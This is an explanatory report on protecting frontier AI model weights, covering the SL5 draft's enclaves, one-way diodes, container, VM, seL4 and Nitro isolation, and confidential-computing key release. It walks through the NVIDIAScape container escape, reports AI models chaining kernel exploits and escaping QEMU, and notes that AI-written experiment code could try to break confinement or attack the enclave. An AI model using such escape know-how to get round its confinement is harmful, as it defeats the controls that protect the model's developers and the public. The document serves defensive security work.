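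The list has to be specific to be useful. If it allowed the Python interpreter to run any script, anyone who could give it a script could run whatever code they liked. The catalogue's notes on CM-7(5) let a company list individual scripts, libraries and drivers as well as whole applications.

Even a specific list only controls which code is approved to run. An attacker who finds a flaw in an approved program may be able to misuse that program's access to the weights without installing anything new. The draft therefore also requires enclaves to contain only the minimum necessary software.

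SC-49 extends the division inside each server, where a host computer normally controls the accelerators. It calls for accelerator hardware that controls which parts of its memory the host can reach and that the host cannot override. Current commercial accelerators do not fully meet the draft's hardware requirements. Until they do, the host's software remains in the trusted computing base of any enclave that uses them.

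Each enclave must also fit in one physical facility, which keeps the heavy traffic between accelerators inside one guarded building. A company can have several enclaves at different sites, but it cannot connect them directly by network. Any transfer too large for the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the strongest states, even with several encryption devices in series.

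### A researcher's program and an AI's experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to change how a covered model is fine-tuned. She writes the code at a workstation on the SL5 Network. If she needs a dataset from the internet, it first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools screen it there for content meant to corrupt or manipulate AI models, and people review whatever they flag. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

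She can try the code on a lower-risk model without the full human review. To use it on the covered model, she submits it for testing. Once it passes, the company signs it and adds it to the list, and the finished program crosses into the enclave. The accelerators check the signature again before they run it. Results come back to her through the enclave's interface.

If the program crashes on the covered model, she cannot open a console inside the enclave to investigate. She has to work out what went wrong from the permitted output, or write a diagnostic program and have that tested and signed too. If each approval took a working day, ten rounds of debugging would take two weeks, whereas someone with interactive access might finish them in an afternoon. The draft does not set an approval time, and automated tests could make approval much faster.

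A company could reduce the delay by approving a flexible program once and letting researchers change its settings. This works for settings such as the learning rate. But if the settings can describe any computation, the approved program has become an interpreter, and researchers can use it to run unapproved code.

An experiment designed by an AI can run outside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues give automated AI research, in which covered models write and run experiments, as a main use of the SL5 Network. For example, a covered model running in the enclave might look for a faster training method. The experimental code it writes leaves as text and runs elsewhere on the SL5 Network, on a confined physical or virtual machine with few privileges. The code might train a small new model from scratch, and the results can go back to the covered model as input for its next attempt.

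Nobody has to review this code fully before it runs, which matters if a model produces far more experiments than people could read. Malicious code could falsify its results or waste computing time, but the machine holds no covered weights for it to copy. It could still try to break out of its confinement and steal other research, or attack the enclave through its interface.

The arrangement only suits experiments that don't need the covered weights. Any code the AI writes to modify or examine a covered model must be tested and signed, like the researcher's. Small models can stand in for large ones in some research but not all, so how much the boundary slows a company down will depend largely on the share of experiments that can run outside it.

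### RAND's design for finished models

A data centre that only runs finished models doesn't need to accept new research code, so its rules can be much stricter. The facilities RAND proposes consist of separate realms joined by one-way data diodes and formally verified protocols. The design is meant to protect users' data and the model's algorithms as well as its weights. It includes only the features its purpose requires, from the initial concept down to the circuits.

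Comer and Young made similar choices, accepting a service that works intermittently and answers with some delay. Their data centre would have fixed software without networking, custom single-purpose equipment, tight limits on what can physically enter, and as few people on site as possible. They also concluded that a "general purpose + controls" approach has "limited upside".

That criticism applies at least partly to the SL5 draft, which adds a long list of controls to an environment where people still do general research. But a company cannot develop its next model on fixed software. It could use both designs, moving a model to a RAND-style facility once its training is complete.

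A data diode is a link that can carry data in only one direction. One common type has a light source at the sending end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has nothing that could send a signal back, so no software flaw can reverse the flow.

Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, distinguish a hardware diode from an ordinary connection with its outgoing side switched off in software. Both carry data one way when they work correctly, but the ordinary connection still has the hardware to transmit, so an attacker who takes over the software may be able to switch transmission back on. A hardware diode therefore removes the controlling software from the trusted computing base, where it would otherwise remain.

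Putting these parts together gives some idea of how such a facility could answer a query. The following route is an illustration, not RAND's specification:

1. The query arrives in an intake realm, which checks who sent it and converts it to a simple, fixed format.
2. A diode pointing inwards carries the query to the realm that holds the weights. Not even a confirmation of receipt can come back this way, so the sender has to repeat messages or include extra data for correcting errors.
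3. The model computes an answer on its fixed software.
4. A diode pointing outwards carries the answer to a release realm, which checks its format and length before passing it to the user.

An attacker who took over the intake realm could send harmful messages to the model's realm but couldn't read anything from it over that link. An attacker who took over the release realm could read what came out of the model's realm but couldn't use that link to send anything in. With an ordinary two-way connection, compromising a single gateway would let an attacker do both.

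The two diodes still form a loop, though, and any user who can ask a question and read the answer has access to both ends. If the model's software has a flaw that a crafted query can exploit, an attacker can send instructions in through one diode and receive pieces of the weights through the other. The software in the model's realm must therefore still be small and sound, and something must limit how much data leaves.

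The outward diode protects less against theft than the inward one. It stops attackers from entering through the outgoing link, but it transmits any data it receives, including stolen weights. A facility with only an inward diode could not leak its weights over that link, but it could not send answers over it either. The AI terminal that Srinivasan and Vasu propose is close to this inward-only design. It has no network connection, receives data by one-way broadcast and gives its output only optically, so the user has to be nearby.

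One-way links also do not make incoming data safe. Srinivasan and Vasu list ways to attack a receiver that never replies, including malformed packets that exploit its decoder and compressed files that expand until they exhaust its memory. They propose checking a cryptographic signature before processing anything else. This works well for software updates, which come from one known source. It is less complete for queries, because a signature can show which user sent a message but not whether it is harmful.

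They claim to prove that their terminal has no attack surface a remote attacker could reach. The result depends heavily on their assumptions. They treat anyone transmitting radio signals to the terminal as a physical attacker, however far away, assume that the hardware and firmware were sound on arrival, and trust whoever operates the broadcast. Srinivasan works for a company, 6Hats AI Labs, and a provisional patent application covers parts of the design. Their distinction between hardware and software enforcement remains valid without the proof.

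Formal verification could establish that a protocol between realms follows rules simple enough to state precisely. For example, it might prove that each accepted query produces at most one answer, that no answer exceeds a set length and that no other kind of message can cross. Proving that an answer contains no hidden trace of the weights would be much harder, because every answer is computed from them.

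### What partitioning costs

The best-known objection is that isolation slows research. Thiergart, who leads the SL5 effort, said in 2025 that the extreme separation of information typical of secret US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She also doubted that leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

The 2026 draft partly addresses both concerns. Its strictest software rules apply only inside the enclaves, and researchers elsewhere on the SL5 Network can test ideas quickly. They can also work from a city office if the company builds it to the required standard. The draft mostly burdens people who work directly with covered models. It probably burdens interpretability researchers most, since they often explore a model step by step without knowing in advance what they will want to look at.

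Nobody yet knows how much productivity would be lost behind an air gap. Measuring this is one of the projects that the SL5 team wants new researchers to take on, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a recruitment page from a training programme for AI safety researchers. Until someone measures it, both the claim that the loss is prohibitive and the hope that good design can make it tolerable rest on judgement.

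When a company trains one model on accelerators at several sites, the accelerators regularly combine their gradients, which are lists of proposed corrections with one number for each weight. An uncompressed gradient is therefore roughly as large as the model, so a limit on outgoing data tight enough to hold back the weights will also hold back the gradient.

Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange gradients once a day on physical storage devices. The delay would be a far more serious problem than the amount of data. If a training step takes ten seconds, accelerators that combine their gradients after every step do so 8,640 times a day, and couriers would cut that to once. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single drive.

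Sites that synchronise so rarely would need a different training method, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge in the draft that training across sites may be infeasible. They list the question as open and ask for ideas. A company could avoid the problem by training in one very large facility, if it can find a site with enough land and electricity.

Limited connectivity also has a commercial cost. The SL5 Network has no publicly accessible parts, so a company could not use it to sell online access to a covered model. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether companies could continue to serve models at this level at all. The 2026 draft assumes that the value of leading models will come increasingly from research they do inside the company. That is a large assumption for a business that depends on paying users. Such a business could sell a less capable model and keep its best one for internal use.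 It could instead serve its best model from a less secure system, but a copy there would undo much of the protection.

RAND's design allows some outside use, but not the kind that a popular chat service needs. The design's fixed software also makes flaws harder to repair, so the operator has to rely on the software having few flaws and on attackers having few ways to reach them.

Under the SL5 draft, any computer with network access to protected information must be in a Red Zone, a hardened area based on US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Red Zones generally have no windows and allow no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Only staff with the highest of the draft's five clearance levels can enter unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Employees could not log in to the protected systems from home, and a repair technician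 would need a constant escort.

A company that protects only its weights can restrict its researchers much less than one that also protects its knowledge of how to build models. RAND warns that keeping this knowledge from highly capable states could mean limiting remote work, travel and communication, and that some of the measures might need government support and years of preparation.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, argues that it is simpler and cheaper to include security features when designing a data centre than to add them afterwards, and that some features cannot be left until later. It also predicts that private companies will spend too little on security, because they do not bear all the harm that a theft would cause to competitors or national security. Gekker and colleagues found support among experts for sharing the burden, with partnerships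 between government and AI companies ranked sixth by importance.

### Which parts exist

Most of the components are already in use somewhere. Governments have long run isolated networks in shielded rooms, and companies sell data diodes and network encryption devices. Lists of approved software are a standard control. Combining all of these around a leading AI model while keeping the model useful is untested. Some of the hardware is also missing, particularly accelerators that can fully protect themselves from their hosts.

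The SL5 requirements are still a draft. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, and later versions are supposed to connect them to existing government standards for secret systems. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but according to the draft, their contributions do not imply endorsement. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop on AI data centre security listed a talk presenting the SL5 work as a "new Overlay" and another on a RAND standard for SL3. Official US guidance is also at an early stage, as the analysis by Guo and Tomlinson is an initial public draft with basic recommendations.

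The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice at leading AI companies does not reach SL5, and that on the default path it would probably arrive only after AI had begun to automate AI research. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, an informal judgement based on her contact with them.

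RAND's inference facilities are also a proposal, but the SL5 team has started on prototypes. MATS reports that the team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI companies.

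## What enforces the separation: containers, virtual machines, small kernels and separate hardware

Dividing a data centre protects the weights only if something stops the parts from reaching each other. With some mechanisms, the programs on both sides of a boundary rely on the same millions of lines of code, where one flaw can let an attacker across, while other mechanisms leave very little shared. The table lists the mechanisms from the most shared code to the least.

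| Mechanism | What an attacker inside must break | Trusted code at the boundary | Cost in speed | Known failure or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The shared kernel, or a privileged tool that sets up containers | The host's whole kernel and the set-up tools | Almost none | A malicious container package gave control of GPU servers |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel, then the host's kernel | The substitute kernel, with the host's kernel behind it | Noticeable in programs that make many system calls | Requests to the accelerator still reach the host's driver |
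| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The program that imitates devices, then the host's kernel | Tens of thousands of lines, with the host's kernel behind them | Little for computation, more for network and disk | An out-of-bounds write in optional device code |
| Microkernel (seL4) | The small kernel, or a program that has legitimate access | About 9,000 lines | A small delay at each crossing between programs | The proof does not cover timing channels |
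| Separate machine | Its network-facing software | That software and the kernel and firmware beneath it | Network delay and extra hardware | A flaw in FreeBSD's file sharing gave remote control |

Containers and ordinary virtual machines protect the host from the program inside, but not the reverse. A company can use them to confine code it doesn't trust, such as an experiment that an AI wrote, but putting the weights in a container does little to protect them from the rest of the machine.

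### Containers

A kernel keeps running programs apart by giving each its own memory. A container also gives a group of programs its own view of the file system and network. These programs still share the host's kernel, which they use through several hundred system calls, and a flaw in the code behind any of these calls can let an attacker escape the container. Linux has 26 million lines of code, though any one machine loads only part of it. Containers are popular because they start quickly and run at almost full speed.

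AI has made the kernel a weaker barrier. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a new Anthropic language model. In nearly a dozen cases, the model combined two to four Linux kernel flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Given a list of 100 known kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025, it selected 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working attacks for more than half of those. Some of these attacks would fail inside a container, because containers usually block certain system calls and permissions. But an attacker who takes over the kernel controls every container on the machine.

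A container that runs a model also needs an accelerator, which adds trusted code that other containers don't have. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit connects containers to the host's GPUs and drivers. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains how a flaw in this toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, let a container take over its host:

1. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a small set-up program on the host, outside the container and with full privileges.
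2. That program inherits environment variables, which are named settings, from the container's image, the package of files the container starts from.
3. One standard Linux variable makes a program load an extra library of the user's choice.
4. The set-up program uses the container's files as its working directory, so the attacker can supply the library in the image.
5. The library then runs on the host with the set-up program's privileges.

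The attacker's instructions fit in a three-line file. The attack did not exploit a flaw in the Linux kernel or corrupt memory, so neither a better kernel nor a memory-safe language would have prevented it. The Hacker News (2025) reports a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 for the flaw. NVIDIA fixed it in July 2025, two months after Wiz reported it.

Cloud services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPUs were the most exposed, since one customer could have stolen another's model. An AI company that runs only its own containers faces a smaller risk, but an attacker could still plant a malicious image in the company's image store or trick a developer into running one. Wiz had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit a year earlier. Anthropic (2026) lists another flaw, in runc, a widely used program for starting containers. Its Claude models found the flaw, which let a malicious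 image write to the host's files. Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong barrier and recommends adding at least one that is, such as virtualisation.

### gVisor's substitute kernel

gVisor, an open-source system from Google, keeps the convenience of containers but puts a second kernel between the program and the host. It intercepts the program's system calls and handles them in its own kernel, which runs as an ordinary program. Google wrote this kernel in Go, a memory-safe language, meaning one that normally prevents a program from reading or writing outside its allotted memory. gVisor's kernel uses only a limited set of the host's system calls. An attacker therefore has to take over the substitute kernel first, and then find a flaw in the part of the host's kernel that is still within reach.

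Interception slows down every system call, so it most affects programs that constantly open files or send small messages. A model server slows down less because it spends most of its time waiting for the accelerator. Ghosn and colleagues give an example in which gVisor confines a model server that an attacker may have compromised, to stop it from leaking users' prompts.

The accelerator is again the weak point. gVisor has no driver for it, so it passes the server's requests to the driver in the host's kernel. A flaw in how that driver handles requests can still expose the host to an attacker, even if gVisor's own code is sound.

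### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor's hardware confines it to its own memory. Its instructions run directly on the processor, so computation is nearly as fast as on the bare machine. A program on the host, called a virtual machine monitor, usually imitates its disks and network cards. This program has to process whatever the guest (the software inside the virtual machine) sends to those devices, which makes it the obvious target for attack.

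QEMU, a long-established monitor, can imitate a wide range of hardware. Firecracker, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, imitates only a few simple devices and consists of tens of thousands of lines of Rust, another memory-safe language. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), Firecracker runs as an ordinary program and uses KVM, the Linux kernel's built-in support for virtual machines. A companion program, the jailer, applies standard Linux restrictions to each Firecracker process in case a guest escapes. The host's kernel is therefore still trusted, but a guest can reach only a small part of it unless it first breaks Firecracker.

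Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a production monitor of this kind, written in a memory-safe language. The flaw let a malicious guest write into the monitor's memory. An attacker could easily use this to crash the monitor and might be able to use it in a larger attack, but the model failed to write a working exploit.

Anthropic did not name the monitor, but it was probably Firecracker. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), published the same day, announces a fix for an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker and credits Anthropic with reporting it. However, Carlini and colleagues described their flaw as unpatched, which doesn't fit this inference.

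Memory safety has limits at this boundary. Code that deals with hardware has to use raw memory addresses, so Rust lets programmers switch off its checks in marked sections of code. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in one such section. A small program has fewer of these sections, and a reviewer can look at each one.

The Firecracker flaw also shows how a small component grows by adding features. The flaw was in a newer, optional way of connecting devices that can carry data faster. The default method was not affected, so an operator who had not switched on the newer one would have had nothing to patch. AWS says that none of its services were affected and that running code on the host would have required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel.

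In January 2026, the jailer itself had a flaw that, under some conditions, let a user overwrite any file on the host. AWS had already blocked those conditions in its own services by restricting who could use the jailer's folder.

QEMU fared worse than Firecracker in a similar test. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes how researchers asked Claude to look for a way out of QEMU as packaged in UTM, an app for running virtual machines on Apple computers. After a handful of further prompts, Claude found one in the emulated graphics device and wrote a working attack of about 1,500 lines that let an unprivileged program inside the virtual machine run code on the host. Two cases cannot establish a rate, and the tests did not control for effort, but the result is what one would expect given that QEMU is the larger program.

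Carlini and colleagues warn that language models can work quickly through defences that make an attack tedious instead of impossible, which weakens the case for stacking large layers such as gVisor and Linux.

### Small monitors beneath a large operating system

Firecracker and gVisor leave the host's kernel in the trusted base. Another approach puts a much smaller program beneath that kernel and prevents the kernel from reading protected memory. The computer scientist John Rushby named the idea a "separation kernel" in 1981, according to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*. Other software decides which programs run and how much memory each one gets. The separation kernel only enforces those divisions, so it can be simple.

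This reverses the usual direction of protection, which is what a company needs to hide its weights. Moon, Kim and colleagues use it in *ASGARD* to protect models on phones and similar devices, where the thief may control the operating system. They build on a version of KVM that keeps the essential isolation code in a small privileged hypervisor and prevents the rest of Linux from reading a protected virtual machine. The model runs inside that virtual machine with direct control of the accelerator. A hardware unit called an IOMMU limits the memory the accelerator can reach, so Linux cannot use the accelerator to copy the model.

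The protection added almost no delay. In the best case, an object-detection model ran 1.36% faster than without protection, because Moon and colleagues had also cut the number of interruptions per run from 13 to two. The virtual machine's image, including its own operating system and accelerator driver, was 17.4 megabytes. All of that code can read the model and remains in the trusted computing base. Protecting a leading model may require a larger image, because such a model needs many linked accelerators and the driver for a data-centre accelerator is far larger.

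Tyche, the single monitor that Ghosn and colleagues propose, runs on ordinary PC processors. Software can use it to share a region of memory with another program or to "carve" the region out, which removes the original owner's access. A company could use Tyche to carve out memory for its model server and load the weights only after confirming that no other program can read that memory. In a test where the user, the model's owner and the cloud provider all distrusted each other, inference ran about 2% slower than on Linux alone. Tyche is a research prototype and does not defend against physical attacks.

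### What the seL4 proof covers

On the microkernel seL4, a program can use a piece of memory or send a message only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token for that specific access. A company could give its query gateway a capability to send text to the model server but none for the server's memory. An attacker who took over the gateway would then need a flaw in the server or in seL4 to read that memory.

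*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verified seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly. Linux has about 3,000 times as much code. If code averaged one exploitable flaw per 100,000 lines, code the size of seL4's C would have a 92% chance of containing none, even without verification.

The proof links three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what each operation should do, a more detailed specification of how, and the C code. It shows that each more detailed description behaves only in ways the previous one allows. This property, called functional correctness, rules out crashes and memory errors in the C code because the abstract specification doesn't allow them. Further proofs show that this specification enforces the access rules. They are needed because a kernel could match a flawed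 specification and still fail to enforce those rules.

The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. Zhang and colleagues estimate the effort at about 20 person-years, compared with the 12 cited earlier. Their figure is higher mostly because it includes general tools and libraries that later projects could reuse.

The proof assumes that the processor works as documented and that no device can overwrite the kernel's memory. The original version also assumed that the assembly code, the boot code and the compiler were correct, and it covered only one processor core. Later work has removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors by checking the compiled program against the C code.

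Timing channels are another gap. Two programs that share a processor share its caches, small stores of recently used data, so one program can time its own memory accesses to learn something about what the other has been doing. Lebedev, Hogan and colleagues (2018) note in *Sanctorum* that seL4's verification does not explicitly consider such attacks. Their security monitor divides the shared cache between programs and clears a processor core before another program uses it. This requires hardware that supports both operations, and the design does not address leaks through competition for memory bandwidth.

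A timing channel that leaks one bit per second would take about 500,000 years to leak two terabytes of weights, but less than five minutes to leak a 256-bit key that decrypts them. An operator should therefore not let untrusted programs share a processor with the software that handles the key.

seL4's largest limit for a model server is that it guarantees nothing about the programs that run on it. Accelerator drivers are usually written for Linux, so an operator would probably run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4 and put the model server there. The small kernel would protect the weights from everything outside that virtual machine, but Linux, the driver and the server inside it could all still read them.

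### How AI changes the cost of proof

AI can help write proofs without having to be trusted, because a separate program checks every step. The seL4 team used such a program, a proof assistant called Isabelle/HOL. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* explains that proof assistants typically allow only a limited part of their code to create a theorem. A proof assistant therefore has a small trusted base too, and a mistake by the AI produces a failed proof instead of a false guarantee.

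Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model of about seven billion parameters on about 200,000 explained steps from seL4's proofs, leaving out steps from the test theorems. The model proved 51.67% of 660 important seL4 theorems and 53.88% of 451 theorems from three cryptography projects. The best earlier result on seL4 was 27.06%, from GPT-4 on a different selection of 340 theorems.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) shows why general-purpose models had trouble. Two reasoning models recognised that a theorem came from seL4 and chose some suitable methods, but neither could correctly apply a proof command specific to this kind of work. The paper addresses this with a search in which a language model proposes steps, Isabelle/HOL runs them, and other tools discard dead ends and duplicates. These results date from early 2026 and used models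 much weaker than today's best, so they are better read as a lower bound on what AI can do.

Having a model prove half the theorems does not halve the work, however. Zhang and colleagues gave their model each theorem along with the relevant definitions and earlier results. In a new project, someone has to decide what to prove and find the intermediate results that make a proof possible. AI may eventually do much of this too, but people will still have to read the specification and judge whether it describes the security they want. That is easier for a small kernel with few operations.

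Proofs that took less work to write would also leave the assumptions about hardware and timing in place. They could make it practical to verify more of the components around the kernel, such as the gateway's message parser or the code that loads the weights. They might also help with maintenance, since every change to a verified program can require changes to its proof.

### The AWS Nitro System

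On an older cloud server, a general-purpose operating system runs beside the customers' virtual machines and handles their network traffic and storage, as well as administrators' commands. An administrator who logs in to that system may be able to read customers' memory. The Nitro System, which AWS launched in 2017, removes this operating system from the server's main processor.

Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that dedicated hardware handles most of the virtualisation, storage and networking, so only a minimal hypervisor remains on the main processor. According to Wilson (2026), this does not slow customers down, because it leaves them nearly all of the server's resources.

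AWS also replaced administrator logins with a narrow interface. Even its most privileged operators can only issue certain authenticated and logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. An AI company could do the same for its own staff, with commands to restart a server or report its temperature but not to open a console or read memory. The company would still have to trust the people who write and approve the system's software, because they could add a harmful command in an update.

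AWS (2026) cites a 2023 review by the consultancy NCC Group as independent evidence for its claims about Nitro's security. NCC Group reviewed the architecture at AWS's request and found no design gap that would undermine the claims. An architecture review can reveal a command that should not exist, but it cannot establish that every line of code follows the design.

AWS went further with the Nitro Isolation Engine, which Mulligan announced to other researchers in December 2025 (*Nitro Isolation Engine*). The hypervisor was small, but it still mixed isolation with device drivers and business functions, which made a proof much harder. AWS therefore moved the isolation code into a separate component beneath the hypervisor. The hypervisor still creates and schedules virtual machines, but it can no longer access their contents directly. It must send the engine a request for any operation on a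 virtual machine's memory or processor state, and the engine checks each request. The engine's role is similar to that of the monitor in OpenSSH.

AWS's engineers wrote the engine in a subset of Rust that leaves out features that would have complicated the proof. They proved that the covered operations follow their specification, always finish and make no memory errors. They also proved that one virtual machine's operations cannot change another's private state.

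For confidentiality, they used a property called noninterference. Take two possible states of the machine, s and t, that look the same to an observer but contain different secrets. Every operation must keep them looking the same:

if s ≈ t, then step(s) ≈ step(t)

Suppose a program sets a public value to 1 whenever a secret value is 1. Two machines with different secrets would look the same before the program ran and different afterwards, so the program fails the noninterference test. Real systems need exceptions, because virtual machines have to send some data out, and the AWS proof allows specified releases. A model server would need an exception for its answers, which depend on the weights. A noninterference proof could show that nothing else gets out, but not that the answers are safe.

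The proof grew from about 260,000 lines at the announcement to 330,000 when AWS released the engine to customers, which InfoQ (2026) dates to June 2026. AWS calls this the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud. That is generous, since the proof covers only part of the isolation engine and none of the rest of the hypervisor. But the rest no longer has direct access to customers' data, so the design needs a proof only for the engine. Like the seL4 proof, this one assumes correct hardware, and it also assumes a correct Rust compiler.

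Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026) say that the proof covers the main operations for managing virtual machines, and that they plan to extend it to the management of PCI devices and of interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor to respond. This gap matters for AI because accelerators normally connect to a server as PCI devices. The engine also runs on AWS's Graviton5 servers, which use general-purpose processors, so the proof does not yet cover a large model running on accelerators. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, and they could then check whether the specification captures the right properties.

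Even with a sound hypervisor, the customer must also secure the software inside each virtual machine. AWS Nitro Enclaves run sensitive code in a separate virtual machine with ordinary Linux inside. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), advises customers to treat the compromise of any component in an enclave as a compromise of the whole enclave.

### Separate machines

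Two jobs on different machines do not share a kernel, hypervisor or processor caches. An attacker on one machine can reach the other only through the network or through something else that both machines depend on.

The tests by Carlini and colleagues give some idea of the benefit. Claude Mythos Preview found many Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote attack. It repeatedly produced working attacks on the same kernel when it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine. A local program can make hundreds of different system calls and learn a lot about the kernel's state, while a remote attacker can only send messages.

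Separate hardware does not help much if those messages reach complicated, privileged software. In FreeBSD, another operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw in the kernel's file-sharing service. The code copied up to 400 bytes from a message into a space that held 96. With no human help after the first request, the model wrote an attack that gave anyone who could connect to the service full control of the server. If a storage server had offered the weights through such a service, putting it on separate hardware would not have made it safer.

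The machine that holds the weights should accept only a few kinds of simple message. It needs no file sharing or remote login, and a small program can check the length and format of each query before anything else processes it. The network adds very little delay compared with the seconds a model may take to write an answer. Dedicated machines cost more because a company cannot fill their idle time with other work, but this matters less for a leading model, which occupies whole groups of machines anyway.

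Separate machines often still share a scheduler, a set of administrator accounts and a management network that connects to every server's baseboard controller. An attacker who takes over the scheduler can make the weights server run a new program without exploiting a flaw in any kernel or hypervisor. To get the full benefit of separate hardware, a company has to give the weights machines their own management systems, or limit the shared ones to commands that cannot start new code or read memory.

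## Keeping the host and the cloud operator out of the trusted base with confidential computing

Administrators of the machines that hold the weights can normally read the weights by copying the machines' memory, even if the machines are well isolated from other computers. An intruder with an administrator's password can do the same. If the company rents its servers, the administrators work for the cloud operator. Confidential computing aims to let administrators run a machine without being able to read the data it is processing.

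### What leaves the trusted base and what enters it

A TEE can protect part of one program, as Intel's SGX does, or a whole virtual machine, as Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the processor gives each protected virtual machine its own temporary encryption key, and that a circuit in the memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The host's operating system can still start and stop the virtual machine, but it can't read its contents.

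*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic for running models this way, lists two more properties of a TEE. The hardware disables debugging features inside the TEE, because breakpoints and performance counters would give the host another way to watch the program. The TEE can also produce an attestation.

To support attestation, the hardware computes a measurement, which is a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software as it loads. On request, the chip signs the measurement and its own firmware version with a key that the manufacturer has certified. A remote party can then check that a genuine chip is running the expected software without trusting anyone at the data centre.

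Confidential computing removes the host's operating system, the hypervisor, the storage system and the administrators from the trusted base for confidentiality, but they remain in it for availability, since the operator can always switch the machine off.

Confidential computing adds to the trusted base the firmware that manages protected memory, the keys that sign attestations, the manufacturer's certificates, and the service that controls who gets the key to the weights. The processor is not an addition, because the owner of an ordinary server relies on it too. On AMD's server chips, a small separate processor with its own firmware produces the attestations and manages the memory keys. Outsiders can inspect little of this machinery, and many customers use the same design, so a single flaw can expose all of them.

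### How a TEE gets the key to the weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the rest of the host and the storage system. The weights therefore have to arrive encrypted, and the key has to reach the TEE through a machine that may be hostile. Their reference design works as follows:

1. An ordinary program on the host copies the encrypted weights into the TEE.
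2. The software in the TEE creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The private key stays in protected memory.
3. The hardware signs an attestation that contains both the software's measurement and the new public key.
4. The TEE sends this attestation to a key management service over an encrypted connection. The host relays the traffic but cannot read it.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with its list of approved software. If both are in order, it encrypts the key to the weights with the TEE's public key and sends it back.
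6. The TEE unwraps the key with its private key and decrypts the weights.

The signature has to cover the public key as well as the measurement. Otherwise the host could take a genuine attestation, substitute its own public key, and decrypt the key to the weights when it received it.

Operators often add another layer, called envelope encryption. They encrypt the key to the weights with a master key that never leaves the key service, then store the encrypted key alongside the weights. The TEE sends the encrypted key to the service along with its attestation, and the service decrypts the key and encrypts it again for the TEE.

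The exchange establishes which program received the key, but not whether that program is safe. If approved software has a flaw, an attacker on the host can exploit it by sending malformed data to the network clients inside the TEE. When a company retires a program because of a security flaw, it must remove the program's measurement from the approved list. Otherwise, an attacker can start the old version, let it collect the key and then break into it. The key service must also refuse any TEE running in debug mode, which lets the host see everything inside the TEE.

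Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service disconnected except when a server needs to load a particularly risky model. A model server loads its weights once and may then run for weeks, so this would remove most of an attacker's opportunities with little disruption.

### Three places for the key service

The most convenient choice is the cloud provider's own key service, which may already be able to check attestations. The company writes a policy that allows only the approved TEE to decrypt, but anyone who can edit the policy can change this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a company's administrator account on AWS. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, looks up which key protects them, adds themselves to the key's policy and decrypts the weights without having to attack the TEE. With this arrangement, both the administrator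 account and the cloud provider are still in the trusted base.

A company can instead run a key service on its own machine, outside the cloud account, so that an attacker who steals the account no longer gains control of the policy. But the company has to build the service securely, connect it to the TEE over an outside network and check attestations correctly, which is easy to get wrong. It still has to trust its own administrators, unless it restricts what they can do on that machine.

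The strictest option puts the key service inside the TEE that runs the model, so the key originates there and never leaves. RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. But some TEEs have no permanent storage of their own. One workaround is to keep a TEE running constantly and hold the key in its encrypted memory, but a power cut could then destroy the only key to the weights. A company would probably want a backup, which would need protection as strong as the original's.

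None of these options protects copies made before encryption. Companies usually train models outside a TEE, so the finished weights are unencrypted on the training machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend either destroying those copies once the encrypted version is ready or training the model inside a TEE as well.

### Bringing the accelerator inside

The accelerator computes with the weights, so the protection has to extend to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe designs with one TEE and with two. In the one-TEE design, the accelerator obtains the key and decrypts the weights itself, while the host's processor only passes encrypted files along. In the two-TEE design, a TEE on the host's processor decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the accelerator and sends them to it, so the trusted base includes the processor and all the software in its TEE.

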